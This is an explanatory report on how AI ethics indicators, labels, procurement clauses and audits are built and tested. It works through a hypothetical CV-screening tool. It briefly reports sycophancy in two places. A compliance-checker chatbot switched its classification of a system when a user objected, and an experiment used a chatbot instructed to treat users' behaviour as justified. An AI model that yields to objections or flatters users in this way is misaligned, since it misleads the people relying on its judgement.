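| Employer | Cut-off score, applicants' sex, overrides, complaints, hires | Why the tool gave a particular score |

If women's scores suddenly fall, no single party can fully explain why. The employer can see the drop, the vendor can test whether career breaks are the cause, and the model maker can say whether it changed the model that week.

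The AI Act requires the vendor and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that the vendor needs to comply. Suppliers of free and open-source tools are exempt, unless they supply a general-purpose model. The Omnibus made breaches of the written-agreement requirement punishable by fines. But the agreement has to cover only what the vendor needs to comply, so the employer should write its own needs into its contract with the vendor. For the CV tool, these would include notice before each model update and the version number for every score.

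If the employer instead skips the vendor and uses a general chatbot to rank applicants, it can itself become the provider under the law, because it has given the chatbot a high-risk purpose. The chatbot's maker must then supply technical documentation, information about known limitations and failures, and access for testing. However, the maker owes none of this if it has clearly specified, for example in its terms of use, that nobody may turn its product into a high-risk system. The employer could then have a provider's duties but hardly any of the evidence needed to fulfil them.

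Privacy rules also limit what employers can share with vendors. The Omnibus allows employers to process sensitive data, such as applicants' ethnicity, where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They may not pass the data to other parties, and must delete them once the bias is corrected or the retention period ends. An employer could therefore calculate selection rates by ethnic group and send the vendor the totals, but not the individual records the vendor would need to test other explanations for a gap. Nobody could repeat the calculation once the data are deleted, so the employer should keep the totals and a description of its method.

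### Grading a system made of parts

One of the two rules in VDE SPEC 90012 for systems with several suppliers is the partial label. A component's maker can prove the component's grade on the indicators that apply to it, and the integrator can use that grade without checking it again. If 200 vendors build on the same language model, its maker has to document the training data once instead of answering 200 questionnaires.

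The second rule gives each indicator the lowest grade that any part receives. Suppose the vendor gets an A for documenting the origin of its hiring data, but the model maker gets a D because it gives only general information about the origin of its data. The tool then gets a D, so the vendor cannot use good documentation of its own small data set to conceal a poorly documented model. The rule also gives vendors a reason to choose suppliers that disclose more.

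Averaging weakens the effect at the criterion level. If the tool also gets an A for analysing the data's characteristics, it gets a C for the criterion on data-set documentation.

The partial label has a more basic limit, because some grades depend on how the integrator uses the component. For example, the indicator on the data's characteristics partly concerns whether the data suit the setting where the system will operate. A model maker cannot judge whether its data suit recruitment if it does not know that anyone will use the model to screen CVs. The specification allows a component to carry a grade only where it makes sense to assign one, which for this indicator requires the model maker and the vendor to assess it together. Transferring a grade for the data's origin is much safer, since the origin stays the same whatever the vendor builds.

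### The people who label the data

Some ethical problems in an AI system's supply chain cannot be detected by examining the finished tool. Hauschke and Hildebrandt define clickwork as the human task of labelling or collecting data for machine learning. In January 2023, Time magazine reported that workers in Kenya earned less than $2 an hour labelling descriptions of violence and sexual abuse so that OpenAI could build a filter for harmful text. A contractor, Sama, employed the workers, and those Time interviewed said the work had left them mentally scarred.

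A CV tool could have equal selection rates, an accurate override log and few complaints, and still depend on work like this. The relevant evidence is contracts, pay records, working hours, the support offered to people who read disturbing material, and interviews with the workers. The employer using the tool has none of this evidence, and the model maker may not have it either if its contractor hires subcontractors. The VDE catalogue includes working conditions in the supply chain under fairness, so an assessor who follows it must at least ask about them.

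Labelling conditions can also affect how well the tool works. Suppose the vendor paid workers per item to mark 40,000 old CVs as strong or weak, and they spent ten seconds on each. They would have had little time to notice that a career break followed ten years of excellent work, and the tool would have learned from their hasty judgements. A record of pay and time per item is therefore evidence of how the vendor treated the workers and how far the labels can be trusted.

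### How much model makers disclose

Buyers who have no contract with a model maker depend on what it publishes. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers at Stanford and other universities, measures how much companies disclose, using 100 yes-or-no indicators. These cover how a company builds its main model (including the data, labour and computing power involved), what the model can do, and how people use it after release. A company scores one point for each indicator it satisfies.

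| Edition | Companies | Average score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | 37 |
| 2024 | 14 | 58 |
| 2025 | 13 | 40 |

In the 2025 edition, published in December, IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. Companies disclosed least about their training data, the computing power used for training, and how people use their models and what effects that use has.

The averages are hard to compare across years. For the 2024 edition, the researchers asked companies to submit reports, some of which included previously unpublished information. For 2025, they added indicators on data, use and monitoring, and scored companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. Part of the fall from 58 to 40 may come from harder indicators and the addition of less open companies. The range within 2025 is more informative because all 13 companies were scored on the same indicators.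 IBM's score shows that a company can publish nearly everything on the list and stay in business, although IBM sells mainly to other businesses, which may demand more documentation than consumers do.

A high score shows that a company discloses a lot, not that it behaves well. A company could earn a point for revealing that it pays its data workers badly, while one that pays them well but publishes nothing about it would get none. For the CV tool's vendor, the results on individual indicators are more useful than the total, because a model maker with a score of 60 may still not have disclosed where its training data came from, which the vendor most needs to know.

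## How to test whether an indicator measures what it claims

An A grade for documenting where training data came from helps a buyer only if the grade measures what the buyer thinks it does. Construct validity is the degree to which a measure captures the concept it is named after. Evaluators can test it, but *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) notes that it has received limited attention in AI evaluation.

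### From a concept to a grade

Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, borrow a framework with four levels from political science. Applied to T1.1, the VDE indicator "Is the data's origin documented?", it looks like this:

| Level | For T1.1 |
|---|---|
| Background concept: everything people mean by the term | Openness about where data come from |
| Systematised concept: one explicit definition | A record of who collected the data, how they collected it and how they handled it |
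| Measurement instrument: the procedure for measuring it | The question, the graded answers and the assessor's instructions |
| Measurement | A "B" for the CV tool |

People can disagree about whether the definition is right or whether the procedure fits it. Wallach and colleagues want to keep these disputes separate, because applicants can argue about a definition even if they cannot follow a scoring rule. AI researchers often skip the definition. Two well-known tests for stereotypes, StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, define a stereotype only in general terms, so the paid workers who helped build them had to decide for themselves whether, for example, a true generalisation counts.

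The definition also determines how valid T1.1 is. T1.1 is close to a direct observation of whether the vendor keeps a record of its data's origin. It is a weaker measure of whether outsiders can find out where the data came from, because a vendor could earn an A with a datasheet that applicants never see. It is nearly useless as a measure of fairness.

### Testing "Is the data's origin documented?"

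Jacobs and Wallach treat validity as a matter of degree, which evaluators support with several kinds of evidence. The easiest to establish is face validity, meaning that the results look plausible. T1.1 has face validity because a datasheet is clearly relevant to where data came from. Four other tests are harder to pass.

Content validity is the extent to which a measure covers the relevant parts of a concept and leaves out everything else. T1.1 covers who collected the data, how they collected it and how it was handled. It does not cover whether the people who wrote the 40,000 old job applications knew that a vendor would train software on them, or whether the datasheet is true. People affected by a system are often better at spotting such gaps. In an example from Wallach and colleagues, disabled people point out that a measure of demeaning language misses the habit of calling them "inspirational".

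T1.1 also mixes completeness with format, so a vendor with complete notes but no structured datasheet fits none of the grade descriptions.

Convergent validity means that a measure agrees with other sound measures of the same concept. An evaluator could pick 50 of the vendor's training CVs at random and ask which client supplied each one, when, and what the vendor changed. If vendors with an A could answer for 48 CVs on average and vendors with a D for 20, the grade would be informative. If vendors with an A did no better than those with a C, T1.1 would mainly be measuring tidy paperwork. The second measure has to be independent of the first. Jacobs and Wallach point out that COMPAS scores would probably agree with those of other tools that use arrests as a proxy for crime, and all of them could be wrong in the same way. A second questionnaire filled in from the same datasheet would have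 this problem.

A measure has predictive validity if it predicts separate outcomes that should accompany the concept it claims to measure. Vendors with good grades on T1.1 should be quicker to find the cause when women's scores suddenly fall, or to remove one client's data on request. The choice of outcome matters, as shown by the health-care algorithm that predicted costs well but illness badly. T1.1 should not be expected to predict selection rates, and failing to predict them would not make it a poor measure of documentation.

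Consequential validity concerns what happens when people use the measure. If buyers demand an A, vendors that kept no records may start keeping them. But a small vendor that knows its data well and has nobody to write datasheets may lose contracts to a large one with a compliance department. Vendors may also drop old data of uncertain origin, even if it includes the career-break CVs the tool most needs to learn from.

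An evaluator has to repeat these tests when the use changes. T1.1 might work well for a tool trained on applications from three companies, but badly for a language model trained on billions of web pages, because nobody could list everyone who collected them.

### Would two assessors give the same grade?

*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) associates validity with systematic error and reliability with random error. An unreliable measure gives different results when what it measures has not changed. Jacobs and Wallach cite a New York teacher whom software rated 6 out of 100 for effectiveness one year and 96 the next. They set aside agreement between assessors because it matters less for purely quantitative measures, but it matters a great deal for VCIO, where a person chooses nearly every grade.

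Simple percentages exaggerate agreement, because two assessors who guessed would sometimes agree. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. *CUAAudit* (2026), a study of AI models as judges of other AI systems, gives the standard formula:

- Kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance would produce. Suppose two assessors grade 100 CV tools on T1.1, and an A or B counts as good:

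| | Second assessor: good | Second assessor: poor | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First assessor: good | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| First assessor: poor | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

The two sets of ratings agree on 70 of the 100 tools. One set rates 60% of the tools "good" and the other rates 50% "good". By chance, 0.60 × 0.50 = 30% of tools would be rated "good" in both sets and 0.40 × 0.50 = 20% would be rated "poor" in both, for an expected agreement of 50%. Kappa is therefore (0.70 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50) = 0.40, which is mediocre, with a 95% interval from about 0.22 to 0.58.

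Correcting for chance agreement matters most when one answer is rare. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026), which classifies responses to AI incidents, reports two sets of ratings on whether each of 300 items concerned board structure and oversight. The ratings agreed for 97.7 per cent of the items, but kappa, which makes this correction, was only 0.73. Nearly all the agreement came from 283 items that neither rater put in the category. Both raters chose it for only 10 of the other 17.

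Evaluators using a graded scale also choose whether and how to weight kappa, since confusing an A with a B is less serious than confusing an A with a G. With linear weights, a two-grade disagreement counts twice as much as a one-grade disagreement, and with quadratic weights it counts four times as much. In *Beyond Training* (2026), two raters scored seven ways of governing AI and differed on two of them, by one point each. Kappa was 0.53 without weights, 0.63 with linear weights and 0.74 with quadratic weights. One more agreement would have raised the quadratic figure to 0.87. A published kappa therefore means little without the weighting and the number of cases.

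Nobody appears to have published figures on how closely assessors agree when they use the VDE catalogue or other VCIO-type catalogues, so buyers cannot tell whether a system rated B by one assessor would have been rated D by another.

Some studies of similar work have reported how often raters agree. For *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), pairs of researchers judged whether companies disclosed particular facts. In *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026), two assessors graded the strength of security controls. In *AIReg-Bench* (2025), Marino, Hunter and colleagues had law students, law graduates and lawyers judge whether 120 excerpts of technical documentation for fictional systems complied with the AI Act. That study measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is related to kappa but allows for more than two raters.

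| Study | Judgements compared | Scale | Exact agreement | Agreement beyond chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* | 1,000 pairs | Yes or no | 85.2% | Kappa 0.67 |
| *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* | 30 pairs | 0 to 3 | 60.0% | Kappa 0.58 (linear) or 0.73 (quadratic) |
| Marino and colleagues | 120 sets of three | 1 to 5 | Not given | Alpha 0.65 |

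The security assessors' ratings were within one level of each other in 96.7 per cent of cases. They disagreed most when a document described a measure but they had no separate file or automatic check to inspect. This suggests that, for T1.1, assessors would agree about a full datasheet or a complete lack of records but differ over scattered notes.

The legal experts sometimes disagreed completely. For one excerpt about credit scoring, one expert rated compliance very unlikely (1) and two rated it very likely (5). Much of the variation came from one consistently strict expert and one consistently lenient one. Without those two, alpha would have been 0.79. Training assessors on the same sample cases might therefore help more than rewriting the questions.

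A seven-letter scale may be finer than assessors can use reliably, so fewer grades might also help. In *The Granularity Gap* (2026), raters agreed moderately on whether a chatbot's answer was sycophantic but poorly on how sycophantic it was.

Replacing people with a language model can make grading more consistent without making it accurate. Marino and colleagues had ten models score the same excerpts as experts. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, came close to the experts' median score, with a weighted kappa of 0.86. Another, o3 mini, scored higher than the median for 54 per cent of the excerpts and lower for only 2 per cent. A model this lenient could give each vendor the same grade in repeated assessments even if that grade was too high.

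### Do good grades go with less harm?

For the public, the most important predictive test is whether systems with good governance grades do less harm in use. There is very little evidence either way. *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (2026), which draws on 1,123 cases from the AI Incident Database, notes that existing research lacked quantitative evidence on whether internal monitoring is associated with better compliance, let alone less harm.

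Incident databases cannot establish whether an indicator measures what it claims, because they leave out systems that worked without trouble. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) adds that organisations define, classify and report incidents inconsistently, which makes even the recorded cases hard to compare.

Good governance can also make a system look worse, because it uncovers more mistakes. Suppose one employer wrongly rejects 100 applicants and its careful reviews find 60 of them. Another wrongly rejects 200 and finds 10. The first employer does half the harm but records six times as many mistakes. In a study that relied on the employers' own figures, better governance would appear to cause more harm.

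A better study would grade the records kept for a sample of deployed tools. Outsiders who do not know the grades would then measure each tool's harm in the same way, for instance by rereading a random selection of the files it rejected. The study would need about 85 tools for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a modest correlation of 0.3. Even if it found one, better records might not have reduced the harm, since careful companies probably both keep better records and build better tools. Buyers could still use the correlation to choose a vendor, but a regulator could not infer from it that forcing careless vendors to write datasheets would protect anyone.

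### When the indicator becomes the target

An indicator can become less valid once people use it to make decisions. Jacobs and Wallach describe US school districts that used changes in pupils' test scores to rate teachers, then used the ratings to distribute resources and decide who kept their jobs. Schools manipulated their scores, and teachers taught to the test. Test scores became weaker evidence of good teaching once teachers had a reason to raise them by other means.

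Ethics reporting in AI research can be cosmetic. Some conferences began to ask authors to state the broader impact of their work. *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* (LaCroix and Luccioni, 2022) reports, citing an earlier study, that these statements often leave out negative consequences and stay abstract or vague. An indicator that checked only whether a paper had an impact statement would give such papers the top score.

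A score can rise under pressure without gaming. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), companies could respond to their initial scores before publication. They clarified, corrected or updated their disclosures for an average of 18.9 of the 100 indicators, and their scores rose by an average of 9.71 points. If they published true information that they had not disclosed before, the index achieved its purpose, which is to promote disclosure rather than good conduct.

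Companies that want a good result can also choose which tool assesses their system. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (Tao, Kahraman et al., 2026) examined 12 online tools that assess compliance with the Act. Ten covered the rules on which systems are high-risk, but only four or five covered each of the main duties for those systems, such as data governance and human oversight. One chatbot classified a system as prohibited, then changed the classification to high-risk when the user objected. These results show that a vendor could shop around for a favourable report, but Tao and colleagues tested the tools themselves and did not study whether vendors do this.

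Evaluators can make gaming harder by combining kinds of evidence that are difficult to fake together. A vendor can write a datasheet in an afternoon, but would find it much harder to also produce a change history that matches it and former clients who confirm it.

Unannounced checks of randomly chosen files help because the vendor cannot prepare only the files it expects an assessor to open, and its staff have little time to reconstruct missing records. If the vendor could trace all but 5 per cent of its training CVs, a random sample of 50 would include at least one untraceable CV 92 per cent of the time.

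Evaluators can rotate their measures, asking about the data's origin one year and about deletions the next, so that vendors have a reason to keep all their records in order. But results from different years are then no longer comparable, as readers of the transparency index found when its indicators changed. Asking the same core questions every year, plus a few unpredictable ones, would keep the results mostly comparable.

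### Can anyone measure ethics at all?

LaCroix, a philosopher, and Luccioni, an AI researcher, raise a more basic objection in the 2025 version of their paper. A benchmark scores a system's answers to a set of test cases by comparing them with correct answers, or a ground truth. Correct answers are easy to establish for pictures of cats, but LaCroix and Luccioni argue that they are impossible to establish for ethics.

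Some researchers have used moral dilemmas as tests of ethical performance. In one, an autonomous car must either hit five pedestrians or swerve and kill its passenger. Philosophers design such cases to bring out conflicts between moral theories, so the cases have no agreed answer. The Moral Machine experiment collected the public's answers online, but a car that follows them matches average opinion, and what people say they want does not establish what the car ought to do.

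A benchmark for ethics itself would need moral facts that don't depend on what anyone thinks. Moral realists believe such facts exist. Error theorists hold that all moral claims are false, and non-cognitivists hold that moral claims express attitudes and are neither true nor false. Philosophers have not settled this dispute, so researchers who score a system's ethics take one side without argument. LaCroix and Luccioni add that even if moral facts exist, no test can include every rare situation a system will meet in the real world.

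This argument is strong against anyone who claims to have measured how ethical a system is, but it does not quite prove that such measurement is impossible. Philosophers' disagreement about moral facts shows that researchers have not justified their assumption, but the assumption could still be true. The point about rare situations limits how far a result generalises, but it applies equally to tests of brakes or medicines, which are still worth doing even though they are incomplete.

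The usual reply is that indicators measure conformity with stated requirements, which does not depend on moral facts. *Are We Aligned?* (2025), for example, accepts that moral dilemmas have no ground truth and proposes measuring alignment with specific definitions in a particular context. In a 2022 draft, LaCroix and Luccioni similarly recommend claims of the form "Model M aligns with the set of values, V, in context, C".

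The reply works for T1.1 because a moral realist and an error theorist can read the same datasheet and agree that it earns an A. Fairness measures can also pass if the evaluator says which idea of fairness they represent.

A grade for conformity to a requirement does not measure whether the requirement itself is ethical. Many employers once refused to hire married women, and a CV tool could have conformed perfectly to that requirement. Someone has to defend the choice of requirement with moral arguments, which they can do without first settling whether moral facts exist, much as hospitals and courts do.

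People who give this reply must also describe their results modestly, and they do not always do so. Hauschke and Hildebrandt write that their model can describe whether a product "adheres to specific values and can be trusted", but an A on T1.1 supports only a much narrower statement about the vendor's records.

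## How buyers, users and affected people use the indicators

The AI Ethics Impact Group designed its 2020 AI Ethics Label for people who won't read a datasheet. The label gives a system a separate letter grade for each of six values: transparency, accountability, privacy, justice, reliability and environmental sustainability. An A means the system fulfils the value completely or almost completely. The group suggested five to seven levels, enough to separate good systems from mediocre ones while keeping the label readable at a glance.

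The rating has no overall letter, because the importance of each value depends on the use. The group expects a system for the courts to need more privacy and fairness than one for a factory, and thinks reliability may come first in medicine. It leaves regulators and users to decide what is acceptable. Suppose an employer is choosing between two tools to screen applicants' CVs. One has a D for justice and an A for everything else, and the other has a B throughout. The employer should probably prefer the second, even though the first has a higher average.

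The group modelled its label on the energy label, which mostly helps buyers who bear the consequences of a bad choice themselves. Someone who buys an inefficient fridge pays the electricity bill. The group also wanted consumers to compare products by their letters, which could work for a photo app or a chatbot. But if an employer buys a CV tool with a D for justice, most of the harm falls on the applicants, who cannot pick another tool. They can benefit from the label only if employers or regulators act on it.

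### From letters to a contract

The group expected purchasing departments to turn the letters into specifications, and even to filter product catalogues by letter automatically. A buyer would set a minimum letter for each value according to the risk of the intended use. Since a good letter can hide a failed indicator, a careful buyer would add more specific requirements. For the CV tool, they might be:

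| Type of requirement | Example | How the buyer checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Label | At least a B for every value | Reads the label |
| Single indicator | At least a B for analysing bias in the training data | Reads the analysis |
| Output | An impact ratio of at least 0.80 | Calculates it from the decision log |
| Updates | Test results from before and after each update | Compares them with the version numbers in the log |

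The European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) work in a similar way but don't use letters. Public bodies can attach them to a contract. The supplier must test the system before delivery against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" set in advance, and must do so in the buyer's environment if the buyer asks. An annex states the required accuracy. The technical documentation must allow the buyer or a third party to check whether the system meets the requirements.

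The supplier must meet these requirements until the contract ends and correct any failure immediately. It must also keep the logs it controls for the whole contract and then hand them over to the buyer. That would let the buyer compare one year with the next. The AI Act requires logs to be kept for at least six months, which may be too short for that comparison.

The buyer still has to choose a threshold, and the contract should state how much data the parties will use and which party bears the risk of an uncertain result. Suppose a city requires an impact ratio of at least 0.80 for the CV tool. In one month, 1,000 men and 400 women apply, and the tool passes 30 per cent of the men and 27 per cent of the women. The ratio is 0.90, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.75 to 1.08. With three months of data at the same rates, it runs from about 0.81 to 1.00. If the contract requires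 the whole interval to be above 0.80, the tool fails after one month and passes after three, although it has not changed. If only the ratio itself counts, a tool with a true ratio of exactly 0.80 will pass about half the time.

The clauses also leave it to the supplier to decide whether the remaining risks are acceptable and to carry out the conformity assessment. The European Commission's *Updated EU AI model contractual clauses* presents a commentary on how to use and adapt the text. Sanchez-Graells, in *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*, finds that the commentary hardly helps buyers put the clauses into practice, and calls the 2025 update "really minor".

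The clause that would help affected people most obliges the supplier to help the public body explain what part the system played in a decision, but it is optional in the clauses for high-risk AI. The European Commission's *Mustervertragsklauseln für die Vergabe öffentlicher Aufträge für KI ohne hohes Risiko* (2025), a lighter set for AI that is not high-risk, includes this duty in the standard text. It also requires the instructions to state, where relevant, how the system performs for particular groups. Both sets apply alongside the AI Act, so leaving out an optional clause does not remove any duty under the Act.

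### Do labels change trust or choices?

An early study, *Certification labels for trustworthy AI* (Scharowski et al., 2023), interviewed 12 people and surveyed 302 whose demographics matched the census. Interviewees liked the idea of labels, which eased some of their worries about privacy. In the survey, labels raised people's trust in AI and their stated willingness to use it, especially where the stakes were high.

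Later findings are mixed. *In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) found that seals generally had no effect on trust, except among people who trusted the issuing institution. *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) discusses one possible explanation, a "trust tipping point" at which labels affect trust most for moderately trustworthy systems and little for those that people already trust or distrust strongly. Differences in how much people trust the issuer could also explain the mixed results.

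Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025), in *Formal verification for robo-advisors*, studied people's choices as well as their trust. They asked 520 people in a German online sample to imagine inheriting €100,000 and deciding how much of it to let an adviser invest. One group got an AI adviser with no information about its quality. A second got one with a certificate from the testing organisation TÜV AI.Lab, which did not yet certify AI systems. A third got one with a mathematical proof that it took account of clients' preferences. The fourth got a certified human adviser.

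| | AI, no information | AI, certified | AI, proven | Human, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust (1 to 5) | 3.16 | 3.06 | 3.04 | 3.27 |
| Feeling of understanding the adviser (1 to 5) | 2.95 | 3.16 | 3.30 | 3.25 |
| Average investment | €51,673 | €54,454 | €56,020 | €59,696 |
| Median investment | €50,000 | €50,000 | €65,000 | €62,500 |

Neither trust nor the amount invested differed significantly between the three AI advisers. The 95% interval for the difference in trust between the proven adviser and the one with no information runs from about −0.34 to +0.10 points, so the proof is unlikely to have raised trust much. The investment result is less certain, because the proof could have reduced the average investment by as much as about €3,000 or raised it by as much as about €12,000, and because the money was imaginary.

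Participants' trust depended much more on whether they later heard the investment had made or lost money. A single result is weak evidence of an adviser's quality, though, because a good adviser can lose money in a bad market.

A warning can also change what people think of a system without clearly changing its effect on them. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people discussed a real conflict in their lives with a chatbot instructed to treat their behaviour as justified. One group saw no label, and a second saw a banner stating only that the chatbot was AI. A third saw a warning that it might agree with them even when they were wrong, and a fourth saw the same warning with a statement that such agreement can harm relationships and well-being.

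The plain AI label had no detectable effect. The first warning lowered people's trust in the chatbot's morals by 0.18 standard deviations, which means that about 57 per cent of those who saw no label trusted the chatbot more than the average person who saw the warning. But neither warning clearly made people less sure that they were in the right or more willing to repair the relationship.

A small benefit is still possible. For the first warning, the 95% interval for the change in people's confidence that they were right runs from a fall of 0.19 standard deviations to a rise of 0.03. The team had decided in advance that an effect of 0.15 would matter, so the study doesn't rule out a benefit of that size. But an evaluator who only asked users whether they had become more cautious would have overestimated how well the warning worked.

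### When a label promises too much

People may assume a label covers more than it does. Tausch and colleagues describe research on a seal for early online shops, which covered business and security practices but led shoppers to expect better products. Similarly, an employer can get an A in the VDE catalogue for tracking fairness, whatever its selection rates are. A recruiter who takes the A to mean that the tool treats women fairly may overrule the tool less often.

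Wording can also affect how people see an AI system. Dorsch and Deroy (2024), in *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"*, gave 478 people guidelines for either "trustworthy" or "reliable" AI in cars. The word "trustworthy" did not significantly change how they judged three specific scenarios, but it led them to see the technology as easier to use and more benevolent, although a braking system can't be benevolent.

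In the robo-adviser experiment, the certificate and the proof made people feel they understood the adviser better, although their descriptions revealed little about how it chose investments. Each description stated what the certificate or proof did not guarantee, which may be why trust did not rise. Every participant whose adviser had a certificate or proof saw such a statement, so the experiment cannot show whether the statement kept trust from rising.

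A good label should raise trust in good systems and lower it in bad ones. Neither the robo-adviser experiment nor the chatbot experiment can test this, because all the advisers offered the same portfolio and all the chatbot participants used the same sycophantic model. An employer could run a better test by giving two groups of its own recruiters the same 200 rejected CVs, including 40 that the tool had rejected wrongly, and showing the label to only one group. If the recruiters who saw the label found 16 of the mistakes on average and the others found 26, the label would be making recruiters less careful.

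### What different groups need to see

Yurrita and colleagues distinguish four groups with an interest in an algorithmic system. The last column applies their scheme to the CV tool:

| Group | What it wants to know | Useful evidence about the CV tool |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | How to improve the system | Which features lead to wrong rejections |
| Auditors | Whether the system complies with the law | Selection rates, logs and documentation |
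| Experts in the field of use | Whether to act on an output | Why this CV got this score |
| People subject to the decision | Whether the decision was fair and how to contest it | That a tool was used, why it rejected them and where to appeal |

Purchasing departments have no row of their own, although they may have the most power to demand evidence before anyone uses the system.

The framework arranges eleven values in a circle, based on a psychological theory of human values. Neighbouring values support each other, and opposite ones tend to conflict. Privacy, security and performance are opposite transparency and explainability. Public interest, fairness and non-discrimination are opposite contestability, human control and human agency. Each value has criteria, and each criterion has signs that people can check, which may be numbers, practices or documents.

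In the paper's example, a life insurer wants to explain its decisions and protect applicants' medical data. Some methods explain a decision by comparing the applicant with people in the training data, which could expose those people's records. Another method is to tell applicants what would have needed to be different for the insurer to accept them. For the CV tool, such an explanation might be "you would have passed without the career break". This would give the applicant grounds to object and an evaluator a claim to test.

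Yurrita and colleagues built the framework from published ethics guidelines and research reviews. They then looked for ways to communicate each kind of evidence, such as datasheets for developers and privacy dashboards for people whose data a system uses. They found many fairness tools for specialists but few for the people affected. They did not test the framework on a real system or with real groups; the insurer is hypothetical. They write that the framework's validity and consistency are "still to be tested". The framework is a useful list of what to discuss and with whom, but there is no evidence yet that it leads to better decisions.

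### One requirement or separate questions

A label that grades transparency with a single letter cannot show that recruiters understand the CV tool while applicants know nothing about it. Martin and colleagues illustrate their two solutions with the radiological robot.

The first is to apply the level that the most demanding group requires. If the operator needs at least a C for transparency and a civilian in the danger zone needs only a D, the robot needs at least a C. Martin and colleagues call this using the "lowest rate", but their example shows that they mean the stricter requirement.

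This works if people need different amounts of the same kind of information, but the operator and the civilian need different kinds. A robot could have an excellent control screen and still leave the civilian with no idea what it was doing.

The second solution is to write separate observables for each group. One question would be whether the operator can follow the robot's processes and results during the mission, and another whether affected people can tell that someone is using an AI system and for what purpose. Recruiters and applicants would likewise have separate questions about the CV tool.

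Asking separate questions helps only if each one keeps its own grade. If the tool got an A for what recruiters can see and a G for what applicants can see, the average would be a D, which describes neither group's situation. Publishing both grades would take little more space and let the employer see what to fix.

### Affected people as a source of evidence

Complaints and appeals are evidence about a system, provided people can make them. Yurrita and colleagues say people need to know which decisions they can contest, who is accountable, whether a representative can act for them, what kind of review they will get and how it proceeds. They also call for a way for people to ask questions and record disagreements. An evaluator can check whether the employer publishes this information, then submit a test complaint to see whether anyone replies.

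Complaints are especially useful for finding problems that the indicators don't cover. Suppose 40 rejected applicants complain about the CV tool and 12 of them mention a career break. This doesn't show how often career breaks lead to rejection, but the vendor could test that by closing the employment gaps in 200 rejected CVs and running the tool on them again. If 30 of them then passed, the break would have decided the outcome in 15 per cent of these cases. The employer could repeat the test after every update and use the result as a regular indicator.

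Affected people can also help choose the indicators and set the standards. In the AI Ethics Impact Group's sample table, a system gets the best answer on whether its explanations are intelligible only if someone has tested them with the people they are meant for. It gets the next best answer if those people can complain or ask questions. Another indicator is whether a competent authority settles disputes about transparency.

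Consulting affected people does not guarantee that they influence the decision. Amsterdam went ahead with its Smart Check pilot despite criticism from its council of welfare recipients, and dropped the tool only after the pilot produced poor results. This is only one case, but it shows why an evaluator should not treat consultation as proof that a system reflects what affected people want.

A panel of applicants could also become a formality. Andreas Kaminski, a philosopher whose department belonged to the AI Ethics Impact Group, warns in HLRS's *Putting Ethics into Practice in Artificial Intelligence* that companies' internal advisory boards could quickly become "pro forma and ineffective".

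An evaluator can check a panel's influence by comparing its proposals with the system's change history. The evaluator should separately count the proposals that would change decisions, because the employer might adopt 12 of 20 proposals, all about the wording of rejection emails, and refuse every proposal to change the cut-off score or the treatment of career breaks. The employer should also write down its planned changes before the panel meets, so that it can't later credit the panel with them.

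## How auditors collect and judge the evidence

An audit is a check of a system against stated requirements by someone outside the team responsible for it. Auditors use the same outputs, effects and records as other evaluators, but they choose which files to open instead of accepting the ones the vendor or employer offers. The value of an audit depends on what the auditor can see, who pays for the work and whether anyone acts on the result. New York City has useful evidence on all three because it has required employers to publish audits of certain hiring tools since July 2023.

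### An audit of the CV tool, step by step

The auditor and the employer first agree on the scope of the audit, meaning which version of the tool, which jobs and which months it covers. If they choose all applications for sales jobs from January to June, the findings will not apply to warehouse jobs, even if the employer also uses the tool to fill those.

Next, they write down the requirements before anyone looks at the data. Otherwise, the employer could wait for the results and pick the measure on which the tool does best. The requirements here are that at most 10 per cent of rejections are wrong and that recruiters read a sample of rejected files every week.

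The auditor needs access to the decision log, the rejected CVs, the software's record of which files staff opened, and the recruiters. If the employer withholds the CVs, the auditor cannot tell how many rejections were wrong. The report should state this rather than drop the requirement without saying so.

Before drawing a sample, the auditor checks that the log is complete. If the recruitment website sent 12,000 confirmations in six months but the log has 11,400 rows, 600 applications are missing, and they may differ from the rest. Once the employer has found them, the auditor draws 300 rejected files at random. The auditor can also pick 50 files from applicants with career breaks to check for a suspected weakness, but must keep them out of the overall estimate because they are not typical.

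Two experienced recruiters from another company read the 300 files without seeing the tool's scores. They conclude that 45 of these applicants, or 15 per cent, should have passed. The 95 per cent interval runs from about 11 to 19 per cent, so the tool's failure to meet the 10 per cent limit is unlikely to be due to chance.

Interviews help explain such a result. The manager tells the auditor that recruiters read rejected files every Friday, but the recruiters, interviewed separately, say they skip this when they are busy. The auditor compares both accounts with the records. There is a signed review sheet for each of the 26 weeks, but the software recorded staff opening rejected files in only nine of them. The other 17 sheets therefore appear to be for reviews that never took place.

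A finding should state the requirement, the evidence and the size of the shortfall. An employer can use evidence to dispute "Recruiters did the weekly review in nine of 26 weeks", but "The tool is unethical" is too vague to check. The employer should have a chance to correct factual errors in the draft report, but the auditor should decide the conclusions.

A few months later, the auditor draws a new random sample and repeats the tests, because new instructions to staff do not prove that anything has changed. Rereading the same 300 files would show only whether the employer had corrected those files.

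### What each kind of access allows an auditor to conclude

| Access | What the auditor can show about the CV tool | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| From outside | It treats two nearly identical test applications differently | Real applicants' selection rates, and often the cause of the difference |
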